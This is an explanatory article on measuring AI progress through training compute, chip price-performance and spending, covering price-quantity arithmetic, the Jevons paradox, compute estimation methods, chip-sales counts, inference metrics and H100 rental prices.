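# Compute, price-performance and spending as measures of AI progress

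## Price, quantity and spending: the arithmetic behind the three measures

Compute, price-performance and spending measure the resources that go into artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to build or run an AI system. Price-performance is the computing performance that one dollar buys. Spending is the amount companies pay for chips, data centers and rented computing. Researchers and investors follow these inputs largely because they are easier to count than how capable AI systems are becoming and how much useful work they do, which is what people mostly want to know.

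Spending equals price times quantity. A company's computing bill can therefore double because the company uses twice as much, because the price doubles, or through some mix of the two, and nobody can tell which from the bill alone. Spending grows more slowly than the quantity of computing bought when prices fall, and faster when prices rise. The price of AI computing has fallen in some recent years and risen in others.

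### Operations, chips and tokens

In this field, an operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, the binary version of scientific notation. A number of FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a speed. The plural "FLOPs" can mean either, so *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* recommends dropping it.

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, or on chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own AI work. Analysts compare different chips with Nvidia's H100 GPU and state their combined computing power as a number of H100-equivalents. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a numerical precision common in training. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40 percent of that speed would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

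Training is the computation that produces a model. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it has two stages. Pretraining uses large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches the model tasks such as writing code, solving science problems and acting as an assistant. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every user request.

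Companies that sell inference to other businesses mostly charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. As Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, sellers quote one price per million tokens for the text a customer sends and a higher one for the text the model generates, because a model produces output step by step but can process a prompt in a single pass. The median model costs three times as much per output token as per input token.

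Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) compares the token to the unit on an electricity bill. The comparison works for billing, but tokens are not a uniform product. A kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever plant generated it, whereas tokens vary in quality, and their prices span two orders of magnitude across quality grades, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). A token count is therefore a weak guide to how much anyone has bought.

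### Splitting spending into price and quantity

Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year renting H100s at $2 an hour, which gets it 5 million chip-hours. The next year it doubles its budget to $20 million and the hourly price halves to $1, so it gets 20 million chip-hours, four times as many. If the price instead rises by 40 percent, to $2.80, the same $20 million buys 7.1 million chip-hours, a gain of 43 percent. Spending grows by 100 percent in both cases.

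The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by nearly 40 percent in five months, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to index figures in The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. A company that doubled its rental budget over that period would have got about 45 percent more hours.

Percentages are awkward here because they do not add. Taking 40 from 100 gives 60, and the right answer is 43. Logarithms do add:

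change in log spending = change in log price + change in log quantity

In natural logarithms, a doubling is 0.69 and a 40 percent rise is 0.34. The difference, calculated from unrounded values, is 0.36, the logarithm of 1.43. For the year in which the price halved, the sum of 0.69 and 0.69, also calculated from unrounded values, is 1.39, the logarithm of 4. Writers on AI often use base-10 logarithms and speak of orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

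*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, provides data to check this arithmetic. The cost of training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 OOMs, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has been growing 49 percent a year, or 0.17 OOMs. These add up to 0.71 OOMs a year, close to the measured growth in training compute of 0.7. The close match is partly luck, because the compute series starts in 2020 and the price-performance series in 2023.

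Economists call the dollar amount nominal spending and the quantity it buys real spending. To convert nominal spending to real spending, they divide it by a deflator, a price index set to 1 in a base year. For the invented firm, the deflator is 0.5 when the price has halved and 1.4 when it has risen by 40%. Dividing the doubled budget by these numbers gives the factors of 4 and 1.43.

This works only if the deflator follows the price of what the firm buys. Many published series "in constant dollars" instead use the consumer price index, which follows the prices of things households buy, such as rent, food and fuel. If consumer prices rise by 3 percent, this correction turns the firm's doubled budget into a 1.94-fold increase, whether computing got cheaper or more expensive. The corrected figure measures how much ordinary consumption someone gave up to pay for the chips, but not how many chips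 the money bought.

The consumer-price correction is small in Epoch AI's data on chip sales. For each quarter, Epoch divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold by their combined price. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent in nominal dollars. General inflation therefore made a difference of about 3 percent a year, while the price of a unit of chip performance fell by about a third a year. The correction also goes in the wrong direction, because it lowers the measured growth of spending, whereas a deflator for computing would raise it.

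In the same data, growth in spending slowed much more than growth in the quantity of computing power bought. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to sales, in 2025 dollars, of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, so spending grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 1.6-fold in 2025. The performance per dollar of the chips sold rose 23 percent in 2024 and 91 percent in 2025. Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in performance per dollar gives the growth in computing power bought, which was 3.8-fold in 2024 and 3.1-fold in 2025. These figures count chips sold, at the speeds on their specification sheets, whether or not the buyers had installed them.

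### When a price cut raises spending

This section has so far treated price and quantity as independent, but buyers respond to prices. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent, with everything else unchanged. If the elasticity is a constant ε, quantity is proportional to price to the power −ε. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to price to the power 1 − ε. A fall in price therefore raises spending if ε is above one and lowers it if ε is below one.

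If the price halves and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, buyers take 41 percent more and spend 29 percent less. With an elasticity of one, they take twice as much and spend the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, they take 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more. Quantity rises in all three cases, so a rise in spending after a price cut is more notable than a rise in quantity, because it requires an elasticity above one.

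This last outcome is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that better steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, and he called the common expectation that they would stretch its reserves "a confusion of ideas". The coal an industry burns is the number of its works times the average tonnage each consumes. Jevons reasoned that if blast furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls and demand for it grows, until the greater number of furnaces outweighs the saving in each. An average engine of 1769 raised 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal, and a Cornish engine of 1859 raised about 54 million, yet coal consumption had grown enormously. Thomas Savery's early engine burned no coal because it was so wasteful that it was too expensive to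 run. Jevons conceded that the effect might not appear within a single industry, and relied on growth in others to make up for it. British coal production kept rising until 1913, when it peaked at some 280 million tonnes a year, according to APNIC's *The Jevons Paradox and Internet centrality* (2025).

Jevons wrote about tons of coal rather than money, but the same threshold applies. If an engine needs half the coal for a given job, total coal use rises only if the number of jobs more than doubles. By the same reasoning, cheaper chips raise total spending on AI computing if demand for computing is elastic enough. Better algorithms, which need fewer operations per task, also raise the total number of operations if demand for the tasks is elastic enough.

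Commentators often infer from the totals alone that falling prices caused spending to rise. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the consultancy Bain that found the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450 percent. That means 5.5 times as many tokens and, at half the price, 2.75 times the spending. If the price cut had caused all of the growth in tokens, the elasticity would be about 2.5. Axios' *AI's compute wars* likewise describes falling compute costs and rising bills as a classic Jevons paradox.

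The inference is premature because models also improved that year and more firms found uses for them, and both changes would have raised consumption even at an unchanged price. The hypothetical firm bought more chip-hours after a 40 percent price rise, which no price elasticity can explain. Its demand had grown for other reasons, and some of the growth in Bain's figures must also have come from causes other than price.

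Studies that try to isolate the effect of price get much lower numbers. Demirer and colleagues used daily records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models. Several companies there sell access to the same freely available model at different prices, so comparing them holds the model constant. The preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so it is statistically indistinguishable from one. It also overstates the elasticity for the whole market, because it counts customers who switch to a cheaper seller of the same model. Demirer and colleagues therefore read it as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. They leave the long run open, since firms may need a good deal of time to decide whether to use AI and for what.

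Lisk (2026) estimated about 0.78 for individual products, but the figure moves to 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the potential market, so the assumption decides on which side of one the answer falls. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes demand as inelastic overall, with some signs of a Jevons effect among cheap, fast models. On this evidence the short-run elasticity is probably below one. The long-run elasticity could well be higher, as *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) supposes on the ground that lower prices make new applications viable, but none of these studies measures it. (Growth economists care about a further quantity, the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily producers replace labor with computing.)

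### From dollars to performance

Nobody wants chip-hours for their own sake. Between a budget and a result lies a chain: dollars buy hardware, hardware performs operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance on some task. The hardware part of the chain is a product of four numbers:

operations = dollars × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of running time × share of peak speed reached

The last link is different, because ten times the operations does not give ten times the score on a test. Researchers therefore fix the result and measure how many operations it takes. If a new method reaches the same score with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. With such a method, in the year when its rental price halved, the invented firm could do eight times as many tasks of a given kind as before, because it would have four times the chip-hours and need half the operations per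 task.

| Measure | Usual unit | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Dollars | The money that enters the chain | Prices, the use that owners make of the chips, algorithms |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per dollar | The step from dollars to hardware speed | The size of the budget, running time and share of peak speed, algorithms |
| Compute | FLOP, or FLOP/s for capacity | The operations, or the capacity to perform them | What the operations cost, algorithms |

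None of the three measures accounts for improvements in algorithms. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) includes this caveat with its own chart, noting that advances in software often bring large speedups without better hardware.

The price of inference shows how much this omission matters. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model of the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Improving at 49 percent a year, chips became only 2.2 times as cost-effective in that time. The remaining factor of roughly 450 came from everything else, including better algorithms, smaller models that match larger old ones, fuller use of the machines and lower profit margins. The average price that customers paid per token hardly moved during 2025 because they kept switching to more capable models, so someone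 who tracked only that average would have wrongly concluded that AI was not getting cheaper.

Even the number of operations that hardware performs depends on more than its specifications. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

*My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess that, for training, algorithmic progress makes up 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress, with more compute and more data supplying the rest. Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 are consistent with this. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Most arms-control-style agreements on AI rely on inspectors who count computing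 power. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) warned that developers with too little computing power to attract an inspector may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they cannot already.

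## Counts of computing power

Inspectors, investors and researchers measure computing power by counting either the operations used to train a model or the chips companies have bought. Chip counts measure only capacity, and the owners may leave some of it idle or use it for something other than training.

### Estimating a training run

Most leading developers no longer publish the number of operations behind a model, so outsiders calculate it from other facts. If they know how large the model is and how much text the developer trained it on, they use this rule of thumb:

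training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, the computer multiplies by every parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. This estimate leaves out some smaller terms, such as the operations that relate each token to the ones before it, which matter more in long texts. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, and the estimate counts only the active ones.

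The other method starts from the hardware:

training operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, is usually well under half because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, to estimate its training compute with both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time, which is 1.11 × 10^11 seconds, and a utilization of 38 to 43 percent. An H100's peak at the precision Meta used is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization the hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations. That is 16 percent more than the first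 result, which is about as close as these estimates get. Chip-hours lost to crashes and restarts could account for the difference.

Nearly every input to a compute estimate for a closed model is a guess. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, explained that he had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models by assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. After Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026, he lowered these assumptions to about 450 billion and 60, which by the rule of thumb gives 7 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter as much. Because he set the number of tokens as a multiple of the number of parameters, the estimate depends on the square of the model's size. The 31 percent cut in size therefore roughly halves it, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

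### From "AI and Compute" to the present trend

The best-known early series comes from *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in May 2018. They applied the same two methods to about fifteen well-known systems. They found that the compute in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. Doubling every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law, would have given about sixfold growth over the period.

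The trend did not last. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have taken more than 10^31 operations. The largest run known to Epoch AI in 2026 was that of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the extrapolation is more than 50,000 times too high.

Part of the problem was that the sample was small, so the slope depended heavily on the last few systems. One of these, AlphaGo Zero, was unusual because it generated its own training data by playing against itself millions of times. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, compared with about every 20 months in the decades before. By 2024 Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, estimated that frontier training compute was growing four-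 to fivefold a year.

The training compute of frontier language models is estimated to have grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, a range that widens over five years to between about 1,000-fold and nearly 7,800-fold. Among the top five models, Epoch AI counts growth of about 10,000-fold since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying faster chips.

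### Counting chips

Chip manufacturers rarely say how many AI chips they sell, but they do report revenue, so an analyst can estimate the number by dividing revenue by the approximate price of a chip. If a company earned $30 billion in a quarter from chips that sold for $30,000 on average, it sold a million chips. The analyst then splits the total among chip models, using what executives told investors about the mix, and multiplies each model's number by its speed. Epoch AI's database of chip sales covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and is based on financial reports and analyst estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

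Counts derived from revenue therefore depend on the prices the analyst assumes. If the assumed price is 10 percent too low, the count of chips will be about 11 percent too high. Anyone who then divides spending by this count to see whether computing got cheaper will partly recover the analyst's own assumption.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and much of it came from Nvidia's H100. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that there are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has just begun shipping the next generation, Rubin.

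These figures count new chips per quarter, so 2.5-fold growth means that the additions to the installed total get larger each year. That total passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The growth comes from more powerful chips as well as more of them. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips (TPUs), shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in its second. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip became about a fifth more powerful in three months, an increase that a simple count of chips would not show.

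The training trend is steeper than the sales trend, so the largest run takes a growing, though still tiny, share of the world's computing power. Fifteen million H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform the computation used to train Grok 4 almost 400 times in a year. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could in principle do it once in ten days. Most of the industry's chips must therefore be used for other things, such as serving users and running experiments, and the number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to the size of its next training run.

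### Why peak speed misleads

An H100-equivalent is the ratio of a chip's peak arithmetic speed to that of an H100. This measure works tolerably for training, where the software can keep the arithmetic units fairly busy, but much less well for inference. Arithmetic speed limits how fast the chips read the prompt, as *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, limits how fast they generate the answer.

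A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate a token, an H100 chip has to fetch all of it from memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes 21 milliseconds. The 140 billion arithmetic operations take less than 0.2 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

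Operators serve many users at once, so that each fetch of the model's parameters from memory produces a token for every user. But each conversation also needs its own memory for stored results about the text so far (the KV cache). Once a 70-gigabyte model is loaded, an H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, has 10 left for conversations. Its successor, the H200, has 141 gigabytes, which leaves 71. The two chips have the same peak speed, so each counts as one H100-equivalent, but the H200 has about seven times as much room for conversations with this model and 43 percent more memory bandwidth.

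The speed of even a single system depends on how many requests it handles at once. In November 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons published test results for the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubin chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites two of them. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got about 32 per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens per second, and each user got 161 per second, with the first token arriving almost immediately. Total output differed by a factor of 61, although the system's peak FLOP/s was the same.

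The comparison also depends on numerical precision. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and on older Nvidia chips such as the H100, going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubled the speed. On Rubin, according to Nesov, it raises the speed 4.4-fold. One Rubin chip is therefore worth 2.2 times as many H100s in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

AI agents strain memory and communication more than a chatbot does. An agent working on a long task repeatedly sends the model the same record, with a little added each time. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, operators save earlier results instead of recalculating them, so they have to move those results quickly between machines or send each request to the machine that already holds them. The firm also says that long records fill the fast memory, and the overflow goes to slower kinds. Large models add more traffic because operators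 split them across many chips that have to exchange results for every token.

Jason Li introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips, as well as the FLOP/s used in conventional counts. It expresses performance in equivalents of the GB300, an Nvidia product from the generation before Rubin. Such a measure can rank an H200 above an H100, which a count of peak operations cannot do.

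Li then applied the index to the chip-sales data and found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The average installed operation per second therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. On a logarithmic scale, raw compute accounts for 63 percent of the growth in capacity and better-balanced hardware for the other 37 percent. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li attributes the difference largely to newer chips and expects the pace to slow. The result is specific to agents. Short chats with little stored text demand less of memory, so an index built around them would probably show a smaller gap.

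### Compute as a measure of progress

Training compute does not measure progress, because models trained with similar numbers of operations can differ widely in capability. Kaplan puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models at no more than 10^26 operations, only 2.6 times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. The frontier trend of fivefold growth a year would have meant a 25-fold increase. Yet the Claude models are far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high.

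Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed on the day of Kaplan's post that the ceiling includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not stay below it by moving operations from pretraining to an uncounted stage. The ceiling covers only "most" models, however. Nesov points out that the strongest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have taken more, and he guesses 3 × 10^26 operations for the first version of Fable.

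Kaplan's other evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. More pretraining compute lowers it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives figures for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their losses are almost identical, at 0.902 to 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out, has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Ranking these models by pretraining loss would therefore put GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was clearly better. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the scores are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic obtained them under different test settings. However, a 22-point gap between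 models with nearly the same loss is too large for that to explain.

Kaplan's remark about public estimates is also relevant to the fivefold trend. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the estimated growth rate is still right. But developers published more in 2020 than they do now, so the errors have probably grown. If estimates were correct in 2020 and four times too high in 2026, as Nesov's was for Opus 4, true growth would be about fourfold a year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Such errors would also affect studies of software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which also used compute data for individual models, found that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If the recent compute figures are inflated, software has improved faster than that.

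Training compute still has advantages over any dollar figure. It needs no price data, so discounts, exchange rates, inflation and the choice of deflator cannot distort it. An operation at a given precision is also the same in every year and country.

It also predicts performance remarkably well as long as the methods stay the same. In 2020 Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of compute:

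loss ∝ compute^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and the relation held over many orders of magnitude. OpenAI later used such a curve to accurately forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Developers plan expensive training runs on this basis. A count of operations is therefore a good guide to what a company will gain from a larger run with its current methods.

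The amount of compute used in training is a poor guide to AI progress across years, because training methods and data change. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares small models trained at equal compute with combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer recipes and text produced much better models, and the text had improved more than the recipes.

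Multiplying the operations by an efficiency factor for each year does not fully correct for this, because some methods help more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If a developer adopts the method and scales up at the same time, there is no unique way to divide the gain between the two. Small experiments like Patel and Han's, which went up to 10^19 operations, could miss most of the benefit of such a method.

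Algorithmic progress itself takes a great deal of computing, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though the final training runs are smaller than outsiders believed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that puts this into a formula:

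software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In the equation Tadepalli uses, doubling research compute with the same labor speeds up software progress by 37 percent. The exponents are assumptions, and he says his main result does not depend on this particular equation. But if the general idea is right, Kaplan's finding weakens the case for compute as an input less than it first appears to, because some of the progress he credits to algorithms came from running experiments on chips. Counts of chips include the compute used for those experiments, which counts of final training runs leave out.

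## What computing power costs: chip prices and rental rates

A company can buy a chip or rent one by the hour from a cloud provider. For decades computing power became steadily cheaper both to buy and to rent, so people who wrote about the trend seldom needed to distinguish the two. In 2026 buying became cheaper, as the newest chips gave more performance per dollar than older ones, but renting an H100, a 2022 design, became more expensive.

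### A century of falling prices

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec charted how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900. He found that the amount grew a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and even faster after that. He extrapolated the curve and expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a similar chart in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and concluded that the growth rate was rising. By his count, computing per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until the mid-1960s, and every year by the end of the century.

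In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since clerks calculated by hand, depending on the standard of comparison. He found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. He rated machines by what they could do, whereas official statistics mostly rated them by their components, and his prices fell markedly faster than the official ones.

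These charts use a modest number of machines with rough prices. A tenfold error hardly matters when measuring a trillionfold improvement, but it would ruin an estimate of the last five years. AI Impacts therefore looked for more precise recent data for *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) and found much slower progress. The performance per dollar of the cheapest hardware was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century and every eight over 75 years.

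AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, considered only GPUs, because other processors and cloud computing cost far more per operation. It divided peak speeds listed on Wikipedia by launch prices. As a check, it used archived pages from Passmark, a company that tests computer parts, and tracked the 95th percentile of the 50 best-value GPUs, because the highest values fluctuated so much that they looked like errors. Performance per dollar in that series doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12. AI Impacts warned that it looked for mistakes whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining mistakes probably favor results its researchers already found believable.

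*Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across all of them, every 2.1 years among those that machine-learning researchers typically used, and every three years among the best-value GPUs of each date. Doubling every three years is equivalent to tenfold growth in about ten years, which is at the edge of AI Impacts' range, so the two studies' findings differ less than their headline numbers do.

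| Series | Hardware | Years for a tenfold gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1940 to 1980 | Notable computers of each period | 7 | 41% |
| Kurzweil, around 2000 | Notable computers | 3 | 100% |
| AI Impacts, to 2017 | Cheapest GPUs | 10 to 16 | 15% to 26% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2006 to 2021 | All GPUs | 8 | 32% |
| The same study | GPUs typical in machine learning | 7 | 40% |
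| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | 6 | 49% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of hardware. The chip with the most operations per dollar is usually a gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 and performs about 83 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 67 trillion and cost about $30,000, so the gaming card offered more than 20 times as many of these operations per dollar. AI companies bought H100s anyway, because the gaming card has less than a third of the memory and lacks the fast links that let thousands of chips work on one model. A trend based on the chips with the lowest price per operation can therefore differ from the trend in what AI companies pay.

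Price-performance also depends on the number format. The H100 runs about 15 times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones because it has circuits designed for AI. AI Impacts measured 32-bit speed, which was reasonable in 2017 but would miss most of what chip designers have done for AI since. In its data, 64-bit performance per dollar did not improve over five years, apparently because designers had sacrificed 64-bit speed for 32-bit speed.

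Buyers do not always pay the launch price. During the cryptocurrency booms of the late 2010s and early 2020s, gaming cards sold for far more than their list price, and a series built on list prices does not reflect that increase. Passmark's prices are those shown on the date each page was archived, so they include discounts on old models.

### Performance per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI's 2026 study replaces the cheapest or typical chip with the average dollar. For each quarter, it calculates

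performance per dollar = Σ (peak performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

with each sum running over 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon. A chip that takes half the money gets half the weight. Epoch AI defines performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones thus gets the same rating in both formats, and a designer cannot improve the rating merely by shortening the numbers.

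The 49 percent growth rate comes from a trend line through the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The line fits poorly because performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024, 20 percent in the fourth, and 79 percent a year later.

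The growth rate of price-performance depends heavily on one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year instead of 49. The longer record supports the higher figure, though. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, and it has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which is also a gain of about 49 percent a year over nine years.

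Epoch AI had to choose one representative price for each chip, since most have no public list price. It changed the price over time only for the combined H100 and H200 line, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Performance per dollar for this line improves by 25 percent over the three years, although the specifications stay the same. The assumed price cut alone would raise it by about 15 percent, and the rest comes from converting to constant dollars. The prices leave out discounts on other chips and premiums that desperate buyers paid.

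Measuring chips by peak performance is convenient but can also mislead. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China and cut its arithmetic speed to comply with American export rules. By Epoch AI's measure, the H20 offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for more than a tenth of all spending in the third quarter of 2024, and leaving it out would raise that quarter's average performance per dollar by 8 percent. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, so the measure understates its value for generating text.

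The largest distortion comes from Google's and Amazon's own chips, which had no market price in the period. Epoch AI values them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while it values Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Nvidia's gross margin is around 75 percent, so a chip costs it about a quarter of the selling price. Valued at manufacturing cost, the GB300 would offer more performance per dollar than the TPU v6e.

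This affects the level of the series more than its growth. Between the first and last quarters, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold for all chips and 2.8-fold for the A100, H100, H200 and Blackwell chips alone. However, a cut in Nvidia's margin would also raise performance per dollar, so a rise in the series doesn't necessarily reflect better chip engineering.

### Why the rent of an old chip rose

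Rents fell, as expected, until late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a one-year H100 contract at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The range then rose to $2.00 to $2.70 by March 2026, although most observers had expected a further fall as Blackwell chips arrived. The widely quoted increase from $1.70 to $2.35 is between the midpoints of the last two ranges, and the March 2026 midpoint was still 23 percent below that of early 2023.

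SemiAnalysis builds the index by surveying more than 100 cloud providers, buyers and sellers every month and taking the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that the company checks the answers against actual transactions, including a few that it arranges itself. Arranging deals gives it unusual access to private prices, but also a stake in the market it is measuring. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites sources in China who described a smaller rise of 20 to 30 percent since October. Prices have clearly risen, but 40 percent may be somewhat high.

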